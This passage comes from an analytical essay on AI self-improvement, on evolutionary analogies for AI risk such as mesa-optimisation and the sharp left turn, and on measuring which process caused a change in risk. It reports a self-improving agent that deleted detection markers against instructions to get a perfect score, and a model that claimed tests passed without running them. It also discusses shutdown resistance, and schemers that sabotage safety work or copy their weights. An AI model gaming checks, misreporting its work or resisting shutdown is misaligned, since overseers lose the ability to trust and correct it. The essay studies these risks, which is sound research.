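| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
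| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The archive keeps only the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The most informative version is the one in which the original agent makes every edit, because its editor never improves. It still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system. Nearly two thirds of the progress therefore needed no recursion, and better editors seem to account for the other 11 points. The archive mattered more than recursion. Without it, one bad edit handicapped every later agent.

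Some of the gain was also luck, since the winner was the best of many agents on a noisy test. When Zhang and colleagues tested the best Polyglot agent on the full benchmark, its score fell from 38.0% to 30.7%, while the original agent's score barely changed, at 14.2%. The real gain was therefore about 16 points instead of 24, which is still large.

The changes carried over unevenly to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent that evolved on SWE-bench solved 59.5% of tasks, compared with 19.0% for the original agent. But the agent that evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini gained only about one percentage point when it ran on either Claude model.

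These experiments support calling the system recursive, within limits, because a better agent makes better edits to its successors. But the agent can't change its weights, the archive, the rule for choosing parents or the benchmark, and o1 selects what to fix. The design also assumes that agents better at programming tasks are better at improving themselves, which is plausible because editing their own code is a programming task.

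### A perfect score for removing the markers

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the system to fix a fault in the language model, Claude. When Claude's context grew very long, it sometimes wrote an imaginary tool call and its result as ordinary text. In one case it reported that six software tests had passed when it had not run any.

To detect imitated tool calls, the researchers had the agent's code add special markers to the record whenever a tool ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a call. An agent could score up to 2 points, some for avoiding imaginary calls and the rest for using real tools throughout.

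Over 150 rounds, one agent reached 1.67, partly by deleting invented tool calls from the output. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage. It did this by removing the code that added the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The model could still invent tool calls, but the detector could not find them without the markers.

The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, which made cheating less common but didn't prevent it, because the agents could still edit some of the code used for measurement. A scoring rule alone would have ranked the cheat above the partial solution. Zhang and colleagues could find the problem because the system had recorded each change to the code. Finding it would have been much harder if the same behaviour had arisen in the model's weights.

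### How much AI research can AI do?

Inventing better ways to train a model is much harder than editing a small agent. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of that ability by the research group Epoch AI, which measures whether a model can match a recent human invention it has never seen. The invention was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

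The models ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and their write-ups overstated their findings. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the method. These results are good evidence that the models could not reliably replace a successful researcher. They are weaker evidence about the average researcher, because the models were compared with a human idea that had worked, and many human ideas fail.

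*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports a similar gap between carrying out research and coming up with ideas. In July 2026, agents spent six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* attributes this to a lack of creativity and judgement, which better training might fix.

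Agents are taking over more of the routine work inside AI companies. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. The agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs, but only 25% of jobs writing code to run finished models. OpenAI acknowledged that the rise may be partly due to researchers choosing more suitable tasks to hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026).

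Infobae also reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some ideas came from conversations with Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. One researcher credited Codex with key insights, and another said their own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. On Gong and colleagues' dimensions, the scope of this work is very wide because it includes the next model's weights and training methods, but people still complete much of the improvement loop.

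It can also be hard to say which system is the "self". The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fine-tuned a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt. Sol did a developer's job, but it improved a related model rather than itself. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) put both models below the company's "High" threshold for self-improvement.

Partial automation can still speed up progress considerably. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, describes an investigation of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and had unusual access to the company. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate (with a range of 1.3 to 3 times) and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Two months earlier, Naam had estimated that the feedback loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to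 sustain itself. Both estimates can be right, because AI can make researchers twice as fast without each improvement being large enough to cause another of the same size.

### A model of three ways to adapt

Lo and Zhao's *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* shows how much faster self-directed improvement is than selection or ordinary learning in a simple population. To apply its model to the coding assistant, suppose each copy asks for permission with probability $f$ and otherwise goes ahead. In each generation, customers reward caution with probability $p$, in which case only the copies that asked leave descendants; otherwise, only the copies that went ahead do. Each successful copy leaves $m$ descendants.

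A large lineage therefore multiplies by $mf$ in a generation that rewards asking and by $m(1-f)$ in one that doesn't. Its expected growth, measured as a logarithm, is

$$I_p(f) = \log m + p\log f + (1-p)\log(1-f)$$

This is highest when $f = p$. If 60% of generations favor caution, the best lineage asks 60% of the time. A lineage that always asked would do better in most generations, but it would die out in the first one that favored going ahead.

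Growth regret is the growth that a lineage loses by behaving differently from the optimum:

$$R_p(f) = p\log\frac{p}{f} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-f}$$

This formula is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If the optimum is 0.60 and a lineage asks 40% of the time, its regret is 0.081, so it typically falls about 8% further behind an optimal lineage in each generation. Close to the optimum, regret is proportional to the square of the gap, so halving the gap cuts the regret to a quarter.

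In the baseline case, the optimal rate of asking suddenly rises from 40% to 60%. One copy in 10,000 already asks 60% of the time, while the rest still ask 40% of the time. Lo and Zhao compare three mechanisms.

Under Darwinian adaptation, no copy changes its behaviour, and the better lineage slowly replaces the other. Lamarckian adaptation adds learning. Each generation closes a fraction $\lambda$ of the remaining gap and passes the result on. Agent-directed adaptation adds a search before the learning step. The agent generates $n$ variants of itself, each closing a random share of the gap up to $\rho$, and an evaluator keeps the best.

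The adaptation rate $\kappa$ is how fast regret shrinks in the long run, by a factor of about $e^{-\kappa}$ per generation. Write $\Delta$ for the initial regret of the old behaviour, here 0.081, and $U^{*}$ for the largest of $n$ random numbers between 0 and 1. The three rates are

$$\kappa_D = 2\Delta, \qquad \kappa_L = -2\log(1-\lambda), \qquad \kappa_A = \kappa_L + 2\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\log(1-\rho U^{*})\right]$$

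The baseline uses $\lambda = 0.1$, $\rho = 0.5$ and a single variant per generation.

| | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run rate | 0.162 | 0.211 | 0.824 |
| Typical fall in regret per generation | 15% | 19% | 56% |
| Generations until regret is 1% of its initial level | 145 | 22 | 6.2 |
| Generations until regret is 0.1% of its initial level | 160 | 33 | 9.0 |

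The Darwinian rate is not much lower than the Lamarckian one, but the population takes more than six times as long to reach 1%. Most of the delay occurs because the better lineage starts out rare. It needs about 114 generations to grow from one copy in 10,000 to a substantial share, and regret falls quickly only after that. If half the population had started with the right behaviour, selection alone would have needed about 40 generations.

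Extra search has diminishing returns. Generating five variants per generation reduces the agent-directed time from 6.2 to 4.1 generations, but generating 20 only reduces it to about 3.7, because no variant can close more than half the gap. If each variant takes 5% of the resources of a generation of learning, generating five uses the fewest resources overall. On a problem so hard that a variant can close at most 0.5% of the gap, not searching at all uses the fewest.

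### What the ranking assumes

Agent-directed adaptation always beats Lamarckian adaptation in this model, because it adds a search that can only help. Lamarckian adaptation has the higher long-run rate than Darwinian adaptation only if learning is fast enough:

$$\lambda > 1 - e^{-\Delta}$$

In the baseline, the threshold is 0.078, so a learning rate of 0.1 is only slightly above it. With $\lambda = 0.05$, learning would have a lower long-run rate than selection but would still reach 1% first, after about 45 generations, because it doesn't have to wait for a rare lineage to spread. With $\lambda = 0.01$, it would take 223 generations and be slower than selection on both measures. Slow learning can even slow selection, because it makes the lineages more alike and selection depends on the differences between them.

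The stronger assumption is that learning and every variant move in the right direction, with only the size of the step uncertain, and that the evaluator always identifies the best variant. Real changes often make a system worse. In the main Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, almost half of the new agents could no longer edit code properly. An agent that kept one harmful change for each helpful one might make no progress, however many variants it tried.

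The comparison also favours learning and search because it leaves out mutation, so selection can only spread good behaviours that already exist. It measures time in generations rather than days. If an agent tests its variants one after another, each generation takes longer and part of the advantage disappears.

The model also does not describe recursive development in Gong and colleagues' sense. The agent can choose how many variants to generate, but the speed of learning, the reach of each variant and the evaluator stay the same. A system that also tried to improve these might adapt even faster, or it might weaken its own evaluator. Lo and Zhao leave such systems for later work.

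### When the target is wrong

Lo and Zhao then keep the true optimum at 0.60 but give the evaluator the wrong target, so it prefers variants closer to some other value. Learning also moves towards that value, while natural selection still depends on what actually succeeds.

Suppose the evaluator's target is 0.55. The agent approaches it at the full agent-directed rate, so by the evaluator's measure, regret falls tenfold about every three generations. Its true regret falls as well at first, from 0.081 to about 0.005, and then stops falling:

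$$R_{0.60}(0.55) = 0.6\log\frac{0.60}{0.55} + 0.4\log\frac{0.40}{0.45} \approx 0.0051$$

More variants only make the agent reach 0.55 sooner. A developer watching the evaluator's scores would see steady progress throughout and have no reason to suspect a problem.

Selection can eventually correct the population, because the lineage that asks 60% of the time still grows slightly faster. But its advantage is only about 0.5% per generation. The population's regret shrinks at a long-run rate of $2 \times 0.0051$, so a tenfold reduction takes

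$$\frac{\ln 10}{2 \times 0.00509} \approx 226 \text{ generations}$$

Even at three months per generation, that would be more than 56 years. That figure also applies only once the better lineage is common. Starting from one copy in 10,000, it would first need roughly 1,800 generations to reach half the population.

A larger error would be more harmful but shorter-lived. With a target of 0.30, the agent's true regret would more than double, from 0.081 to 0.192. Selection would then cut the population's regret tenfold every six generations once the better lineage was common. Smaller errors last longer because they do too little harm for selection to remove them quickly.

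This correction works only if some copies keep the right behaviour. If a developer replaced every copy with the version its evaluator preferred, selection would have no better version to spread. The Darwin Gödel Machine also had no such outside selection. Only the benchmark ranked its agents, so the researchers had to correct the agent that removed the markers.

A very large search is much less likely to go wrong in this way when its evaluator is reliable. In September 2026, about 10,000 OpenAI agents worked together on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. In about 88 hours they proved that a singularity can form in finite time under smooth external forcing, and they spent another 17 hours checking the proof in Lean. A proof checker rejects an invalid proof however convincing it looks, so people mainly had to check that the agents had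 proved the right statement. Developers have no comparable checker for whether an assistant asks permission when it should.

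## Risk arguments that depend on which process is meant

Several well-known arguments about AI risk use a fact about one process to predict something about another. This can be sound, much as experiments on mice can tell doctors something about people, but only if the two processes work alike in the respect that matters. The most disputed of these arguments compares AI training with human evolution.

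### People as an example of training gone wrong

Evolution favoured people who left many descendants, yet people use contraception. Some writers conclude that an AI system could likewise end up with goals other than the ones its developers trained it for.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) gave the argument its standard form. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches through options for ones that score well on an objective it represents internally. A training algorithm is an optimiser because it searches for better weights. The network it produces may be one too, for instance if it compares several plans and picks the most promising. A bottle cap isn't one, because it keeps water in without searching for ways to do so. The paper calls the training algorithm the base optimiser and a network that also optimises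 a mesa-optimiser, or learned optimiser.

The two can have different objectives, because training tests the network only in certain situations. Suppose a developer trains an agent to reach doors in mazes where every door is red and nothing else is. Two objectives would fit this training equally well:

$$O_{\text{base}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if it reaches a door}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad O_{\text{alt}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if it reaches something red}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

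An agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things get the same score in every training maze, so the reward can't favour one over the other. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the two agents would go to different places. Hubinger and colleagues call this kind of gap between the training objective and the network's own objective the inner alignment problem. The outer alignment problem is the gap between the training objective and what the programmers wanted.

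In the biological version, evolution is the base optimiser and the human brain is the learned one. The premise is about the selection of genes over many generations, and the conclusion is about updates to one network. Connecting them requires only that both processes reward behaviour in a limited range of situations, whatever produced it. Both do, and the maze example makes the same point without biology. Hubinger and colleagues present evolution only as "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, proof that such a mismatch can happen. This modest argument doesn't depend on whether training is called "evolution", but it also doesn't establish how likely the mismatch is.

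### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares makes the much stronger prediction that an AI system will at some point become able to master fields far from its training, such as physics and bioengineering, and that its good behaviour will not carry over. He calls this the sharp left turn and compares it to human evolution. Human ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and both helped them to reproduce. When their descendants became able to reason about reproduction, they didn't make it their goal, and they invented condoms. They also reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering.

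Soares also gives a reason that doesn't depend on biology. Many kinds of training teach a system the same lessons about accurate thinking, because false beliefs cause failures whatever its goals are. Nothing comparable pulls those goals towards its developers' goals. In Soares's story, a company trains an AI to follow instructions, accept shutdown and answer moral questions correctly, and its test results all look good. Then the AI becomes much more capable and starts to resist shutdown, because it can't achieve its goals if it is off.

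Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects that the human leap came from a peculiarity of evolution. Animals learn all their lives, but what they have learned disappears when they die, and only a slight change in the species' genes remains. Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years, which gives

$$2 \times 20 \times 365 \times 86{,}400 \approx 1.26 \times 10^{9}$$

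updates per generation, against one for evolution. Even if culture preserved only a ten-thousandth of that learning, it would accumulate information about 100,000 times faster than genes do. On this account, human abilities leapt when people began to pass on what they had learned.

AI developers have no comparable reserve to draw on. They put most of their computing power into one large training run, instead of repeatedly training a model for a billion steps, deleting it and slightly adjusting the design. Population-based training does have an outer loop that selects among models, but it copies the learned weights instead of deleting them.

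Pope also rejects the comparison between contraception and a model that misbehaves after release. A hunter-gatherer and a modern person have different brains that learned from different experiences, so they resemble two models trained on different data, not one model before and after deployment.

Steven Byrnes had proposed a similar mapping in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). (AGI is artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human abilities.) Byrnes compares the genome to the program a developer writes, and a lifetime of learning to a training run. He expects people to keep designing learning algorithms themselves, because automated search works best for programs that are complicated but take little computation to run, such as image classifiers, whereas learning algorithms are fairly simple and take a great deal of computation to run.

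| In human history | Hubinger and colleagues | Pope | Byrnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | The training algorithm | A search over ways of learning, which developers hardly use | The people who design the AI |
| Learning during a lifetime | Not treated separately | Training | Training |
| An adult | The trained network | The trained network | The trained network, which may keep learning |
| Culture | Not treated separately | Passing knowledge on as training data | AI systems developing new ideas by themselves |

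### Replies to Pope

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* disputes the claim that evolution provides no evidence at all. Mowshowitz argues that if people had consciously pursued reproduction and their abilities had grown slowly and steadily, everyone would have found that reassuring, so the opposite outcome should be at least slightly worrying. This is a fair point about evidence in general, but Pope could answer that the human case stops being informative once we know what caused the leap in human abilities and know that AI training lacks that cause.

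In *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, Jan Kulveit questions whether we know why human abilities grew so quickly. Many animals pass on more than genes. Young animals imitate their parents, and beavers inherit dams. In parts of the monkey brain, about 10% of neurons respond both when the monkey acts and when it sees another do the same, which could support a great deal of imitation. If passing on learning was so valuable and the means already existed, it is odd that only humans advanced this way. The cause could have been a specific breakthrough, such as a particular step in symbolic language, that opened up many other advances. A reader of Pope's post adds that human abilities jumped again with farming, long after culture began.

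Kulveit's reply weakens Pope's conclusion but doesn't restore Soares's. If nobody knows why human abilities leapt, nobody can rule out a similar cause in AI training or identify one there.

Mowshowitz also challenges Pope's conditions for a repeat of the human leap. Pope says a developer would have to build an obvious inner learner on purpose, give it about a billion times more optimisation than the outer process, and leave it unsupervised. Mowshowitz replies that an accidental inner learner would be just as dangerous, and that it would only need to be better than the outer process at the things that matter. He is right about the danger, but a smaller advantage would also produce a smaller leap, and the comparison with human history was meant to establish the size of the leap.

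Both writers accept that AI progress could become very fast in other ways. Pope names AI systems that do AI research and AI systems that gather their own training data. Mowshowitz considers these close equivalents of culture, while Pope expects them to be more gradual and to leave time for experiments. Experiments on present systems can help settle that dispute, and human prehistory adds little further evidence.

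### A better version of the worry

Byrnes returns to the dispute in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025). He agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but builds a new argument from the same history. He imagines that a designer called Ev created humans 100,000 years ago. Ev wanted them to reproduce successfully, so she gave them a taste for sugar, an aversion to pain and other drives, and tested the design in Africa, where it worked. Then she left them alone until today.

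On her return, Ev would find ice cream, video games, hormonal contraception and drugs that suppress the hunger she had designed. People's drives are the same, but they have changed their surroundings, and sometimes themselves, in ways her tests never covered. They made these changes by generating ideas, selecting good ones and accumulating them, and evolution plays no part in the story. These steps work in any field, so people's abilities keep growing, but nothing ensures that their old drives still serve Ev's purpose.

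Byrnes's premise is about learning and culture under a fixed design, and his conclusion is about AI systems that keep learning under a fixed training method. These processes resemble each other much more than evolution resembles training. The argument still requires AI systems to go through all three steps with little human checking. When Byrnes wrote, he thought released models barely did so, because they couldn't permanently discard an idea after seeing that it was wrong. Agents with lasting memories and models that developers retrain from use can now do part of this. OpenAI's agents made substantial progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, though a proof checker could judge the result for them. In business or politics, they would need what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of which ideas fit together.

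The story also exaggerates the designer's absence. Ev stayed away for 100,000 years, while a developer can check an AI system every day. Byrnes accepts that this "really changes the mental image", but doubts that supervision will keep up with systems that work mostly on their own.

### Differences that point in opposite directions

Differences between evolution and training don't necessarily make training safer. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that one difference makes kindness less likely in AI. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, far too little for a full guide to deceiving others, so a simple way to make people look like good friends was to make them good friends. Training instead adjusts every weight directly. Llama 3.1 405B has 405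 billion weights, or 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, over 1,000 times the size of the genome. It could store many separate patterns of friendly conversation without any underlying friendliness.

Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, draws a more hopeful conclusion from another difference between evolution and AI training. Evolution couldn't make people care about genetic fitness itself because they had no concept of it until recently. Language models learn what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean early in training, so later training can build on those concepts. Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic, acknowledges that a model can understand honesty without valuing it, and expects AI motivations to remain strange in some ways. But he thinks an assistant that reliably refuses to seize power could be safe even if its long-term goals aren't exactly right.

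The post *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that evolution and training produce different kinds of things. Evolution produces a design for an organism, which then develops a brain through its own experience, while training produces the network itself. Perhaps no genome could guarantee that every adult will pursue one abstract goal, so evolution's failure to find such a genome is weak evidence about training. Evolution is more like trying to make an AI honest by choosing only its architecture and learning rate. The post also argues that experiments on real models now outweigh the analogy, just as actual casualty figures for a war outweigh an average over past wars.

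That evidence is mixed. Narrow training has made some models behave worse in other settings and some behave better. These results are much better evidence about training than people's use of contraception is, but they can't show how a far more capable system would behave.

Yudkowsky and Soares still rely on biology for part of their prediction. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, they note that squirrels hoard nuts by instinct, not because they want to pass on their genes. They expect AI systems to acquire similarly shallow drives, such as a drive to flatter. GPT-4o's flattery supports the claim that training can instil a substitute for what developers want, but not the much stronger claim that a superintelligent system "likely won't steer toward anything good". If the difference between a genome and a set of weights is large enough that training won't reproduce human kindness, it should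 also make people cautious about using human evolution to predict how far an AI's goals will stray.

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares training to dog breeding because developers choose both the training environment and what it rewards. Boudry and Friederich also compare AI to dogs, but they are describing how people choose which AI systems to build and keep. Someone could accept one comparison and reject the other, because a developer may control a training run completely and still have no control over which models its competitors copy.

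### Can a model with frozen weights acquire dangerous behaviour?

An assistant whose weights never change could still pick up new dangerous behaviour if it has memory, tools or changeable instructions. A company that cites fixed weights to reassure customers that this can't happen has ruled out only fine-tuning.

If $\pi_\theta(y \mid c)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives reply $y$ in context $c$, freezing $\theta$ fixes this probability for every possible context. It doesn't fix which contexts the model will meet. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are

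$$(10^5)^{1000} = 10^{5000}$$

possible contexts of just 1,000 tokens. Most are gibberish, but testers can still try only a minute fraction of the meaningful ones. A saved note can lead the model into a context that no tester tried, as when memories of ordinary coding work made an agent refuse far fewer harmful requests.

The reassurance would hold much better for an assistant with no memory, fixed instructions and the same tools as in its tests. The same input would then produce the same range of replies next year as today. Users could still discover an unusual prompt that draws out dangerous behaviour, but that prompt would have worked from the start.

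An assistant with a bad note is just as dangerous whether or not we say it has "acquired" anything. Some people would say it has not, because its weights always allowed that response, but that is a dispute about words. Treating the whole system as frozen because its weights are frozen is a mistake that would lead an investigator to ignore the notes.

### Does a model that passed its tests stay safe after updates?

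A test result can apply to later updates only if there is some reason to think the updates preserve what the test measured. Pope's optimism about alignment methods can look like such a reason. He lists eight methods, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, and eleven recent advances in capability, such as better optimisers and ways to train across many chips. He expects none of the 88 pairings of a method with an advance to cause a catastrophic failure, though some settings would need adjusting and interpretability methods might have to change with a model's internal structure.

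But this is a prediction about methods, which a developer can apply again to each new model. It doesn't imply that a particular model's good behaviour will survive its next update. Reinforcement learning from user feedback worked on GPT-4o in the sense that users liked the result, but the model still became worse for them.

Mowshowitz objects that Pope's examples all come from models of similar ability, whereas the worry is about much more capable ones. Pope usefully proposes picking an alignment method and a capability advance, then measuring whether the advance makes the method less effective. A developer could do the same for a particular model by repeating its safety tests after each update.

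Suppose each update has an independent 1% chance of introducing a serious fault. Without new tests, the chance that 50 updates are all released without such a fault is $0.99^{50}$, or about 61%. At Composer's fastest pace, 50 updates take just over ten days. If the developer retests each version and catches 90% of the faults before release, the chance rises to $0.999^{50}$, or about 95%. The original test is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the retesting.

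Byrnes compares a system that learns continuously to a person whose values can shift over decades in ways that no earlier examination could predict with confidence. This is an argument by analogy, and nobody has measured how fast the values of such an AI would drift.

### Must surviving models want to survive?

Models become more common when people keep and copy them, but this change in the population does not show that AI systems must eventually develop a drive to survive, which would be a change inside each model. GPT-4o, for example, returned to ChatGPT after users asked for it, and this did not require the model to have such a drive.

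Yudkowsky and Soares's squirrel example also counts against this inference. Natural selection favoured squirrels that hoarded nuts, which gave them a drive to hoard nuts rather than a wish to spread their genes. Selection among AI systems could equally favour warmth, low prices or good code.

For a survival drive to spread in this way, it must help models to leave more descendants, and later versions must inherit it. Suppose that 1% of models have the drive and that it gives them 20% more descendants per generation than other models. If every descendant inherits it, the drive is present in about 6% of models after ten generations and 28% after twenty. Now suppose that retraining removes the drive from a fraction $m$ of those descendants. While the drive is rare, it can spread only if

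$$1.2\,(1-m) > 1$$

or $m < 1/6$. If developers remove it from even a fifth of the descendants, it dies out despite its advantage. The numbers are invented, but they show why it isn't enough that a drive helps models to survive. What people do between one generation and the next also matters.

Selection within training can't settle the question either, since only some of the motivations it favours most involve a wish to remain in use. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris note that even a schemer might sometimes risk its survival for its goals, for example by sabotaging safety research or trying to copy its weights to another computer.

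Soares offers a stronger argument that an AI would try to preserve itself, and it doesn't depend on selection among models. An AI with almost any long-term goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't pursue the goal afterwards. A single model could reason this way the first time anyone ran it. The argument requires the model to have such a goal and to act on it consistently. Keeping people in charge of all copying won't remove the danger from a model that meets these conditions. The popularity of surviving models also won't give a model such a goal if it lacks one.

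### The case for a single account

These processes share some of their mathematics, so treating them as entirely separate would also be a mistake. The same update equation can describe outputs in training and products in a market. Buckman goes further in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, arguing that evolution approaches gradient descent under a few assumptions.

The Price equation shows how. Suppose a large population of candidates has weights that vary slightly and independently around an average $\bar\theta$, each with variance $\sigma^2$. If candidates leave exact copies in proportion to their fitness $w$, the average changes by

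$$\Delta\bar\theta = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,\theta)}{\bar w} \approx \sigma^2\,\nabla_\theta \log w(\bar\theta)$$

A gradient method with a learning rate of $\sigma^2$ would take the same step to increase $\log w$. A participant in the discussion under *Optimisation selective versus predictive* describes gradient descent and natural selection as the same "with a squint".

The assumptions limit what the likeness can prove. Selection uses up variation, so without new mutations $\sigma^2$ shrinks and the population stops improving, whereas gradient descent needs no population. In research mentioned in the same online discussion, an evolutionary method and gradient descent led to different behaviour in language models. In the human case, $\theta$ describes genes rather than the connections in an adult brain, so even a perfect match between the equations would not answer Pope's objection.

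A shared causal account is more useful than a shared equation. Mallen and Shlegeris's causal graph can cover reinforcement learning, developers' tests and shared memory together. They suggest measuring a computation's influence in context $c$ by removing it and comparing the model's actions:

$$I(c) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{removed}}(\cdot \mid c)\,\big\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid c)\big)$$

This Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero if removing the computation changes nothing, and the formula doesn't depend on which process put the computation there.

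This approach can catch problems that strict separation would miss, such as a shortcut that starts in an agent's notes and reaches the next model's weights through its training data. But the causal account shows which step to interrupt because it has a separate arrow for each one, and replacing all the arrows with the word "evolution" would remove that information.

The processes are hardest to tell apart when a system learns online. Byrnes describes a system that works on a question for ten seconds and needs what it learned in the first five to finish. Dividing that system into a training process and a finished model would be artificial. Composer's five-hour cycle raises the same problem to a lesser degree.

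An engineer could call that cycle training, deployment or even evolution without being misled, as long as they knew that the weights had changed since the last test and what feedback had changed them. The word "evolution" would mislead the engineer if they inferred from it that versions of Composer must compete to survive. In the process Cursor described, the company replaced one checkpoint with the next, and an old version had no way to keep running or copy itself.

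## Measuring which process caused a change

When a coding assistant stops asking for permission, an engineer sees only the new behaviour, which could have come from a saved note, a new checkpoint or a vendor's choice between candidates. To find the cause, investigators have to compare versions of the system that differ in one known respect. Gong and colleagues describe four units that investigators could measure: a state, an accepted update, a trajectory of updates and a lineage.

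### States, updates, trajectories and lineages

The state of the whole system at time $t$ is $S_t = (B_t, A_t, \theta_t)$, where $B_t$ is the computing substrate, $A_t$ the stored artefacts (such as notes and skills) and $\theta_t$ the weights. The measured risk of a state is $r_j(S_t; J, E)$, where $j$ is a type of failure, $J$ the evaluator that scores it and $E$ the environment, including the test tasks. For the coding assistant, this risk could be the share of file tasks in which the assistant deletes something without permission. A single measurement can show that this share is 6%, but not whether it was lower last month or what caused the behaviour.

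An accepted update is a change that the system or its developer keeps. Its measured effect is the difference between two states under the same reference evaluator $J^{\star}$ and environment $E^{\star}$:

$$\Delta r_{j,t}^{\star} = r_j(S_{t+1}; J^{\star}, E^{\star}) - r_j(S_t; J^{\star}, E^{\star})$$

If the share was 2% before the update, it rose by 4 percentage points. Keeping the evaluator and environment the same rules out stricter scoring or harder tasks as the explanation. But the agent may also have saved new notes in the week of the update, and those could have caused the change.

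For stronger evidence of a cause, Gong and colleagues propose starting with two matching copies and freezing one channel of change, such as memory writes, in only one of them. After $h$ steps, the effect of that channel is

$$\Gamma_{t,h}[g] = \mathbb{E}\left[g\left(Z_{t+h}^{\text{evo}}\right) - g\left(Z_{t+h}^{\text{freeze}}\right)\right]$$

Here $Z$ is the system together with its environment, evaluator and update procedure, and $g$ is whatever the investigators measure, such as the risk. Giving both copies identical tasks isolates the effect of updating. If each copy works with its own users instead, the result also includes indirect effects. For example, users might give more deletion jobs to the copy that no longer asks.

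Measuring a trajectory, or series of updates, can reveal cumulative drift, a failure that appears late, or one that returns after a repair. Shao and colleagues tested two models every ten steps during 200 steps of training on self-generated data and found that their safety declined gradually. Zhao and colleagues tested agents with growing memories every 20 steps and found that unsafe behaviour rose sharply at first, then stayed high. A trajectory shows when risk changed, which narrows the search for a cause, but several things may have changed at once. Investigators also have to separate the rate of failure from the number of opportunities. An assistant that skips 2% of checks will cause two incidents in 100 tasks and 20 in 1,000, even though its failure rate is the same.

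To study a lineage, investigators draw a graph with an arrow from each model or artefact to whatever derives from it, through fine-tuning, training data, merging or reuse. They can then count how many descendants have a fault and how many steps it has spread. Suppose ten products derive from the assistant, and testers examine four and find that three skip the check. At least three products have the fault, and the other six are untested. The arrows show only how a fault could have spread. Two descendants may share one because their developers used the same public dataset. To show that a descendant inherited the fault, investigators need an experiment, such as retraining the descendant without the suspect data.

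### Risk added by selection

Selection can raise risk even when the candidates are no riskier than before. Let $q_k$ be candidate $k$'s share of the proposals and $p_k$ its share after selection, for instance the fraction of users who receive it. If $r_{j,k}^{\star}$ is its risk under a fixed reference evaluator, the selection-induced shift is

$$\Delta_{\text{sel},j} = \sum_k (p_k - q_k)\, r_{j,k}^{\star}$$

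Suppose the vendor starts with three versions of the assistant, each used by a third of users. They skip the check in 1%, 2% and 9% of tasks, an average of 4%. The version that skips it most often also finishes the most work, so the vendor gives that version to 60% of users and each of the others to 20%.

| | Risk | Share when proposed | Share after selection | Contribution to the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
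| Version A | 1% | 1/3 | 0.2 | −0.13 points |
| Version B | 2% | 1/3 | 0.2 | −0.27 points |
| Version C | 9% | 1/3 | 0.6 | +2.40 points |
| Average or total | 4% before, 6% after | 1 | 1 | +2.00 points |

The shift is the covariance term of the Price equation, applied to one vendor's candidates. Its size depends on which candidates the vendor considered. If all three had skipped the check in 9% of tasks, the shift would have been zero, even though every user would have received a risky version. The formula also doesn't explain why the riskiest version did well, or why the vendor's training produced it.

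The vendor can find out whether a new evaluator caused the change by scoring the same three candidates with the old one. Suppose the old evaluator would have led to shares of 50%, 40% and 10%. The average risk would then have been 2.2%, so changing the evaluator raised it by 3.8 percentage points.

Rescoring also guards against false alarms. If the vendor's dashboard shows violations rising from 4% to 9%, but rescoring both months' saved transcripts with the old evaluator gives 4% for each, then the new evaluator is stricter and the assistant's measured behaviour hasn't changed.

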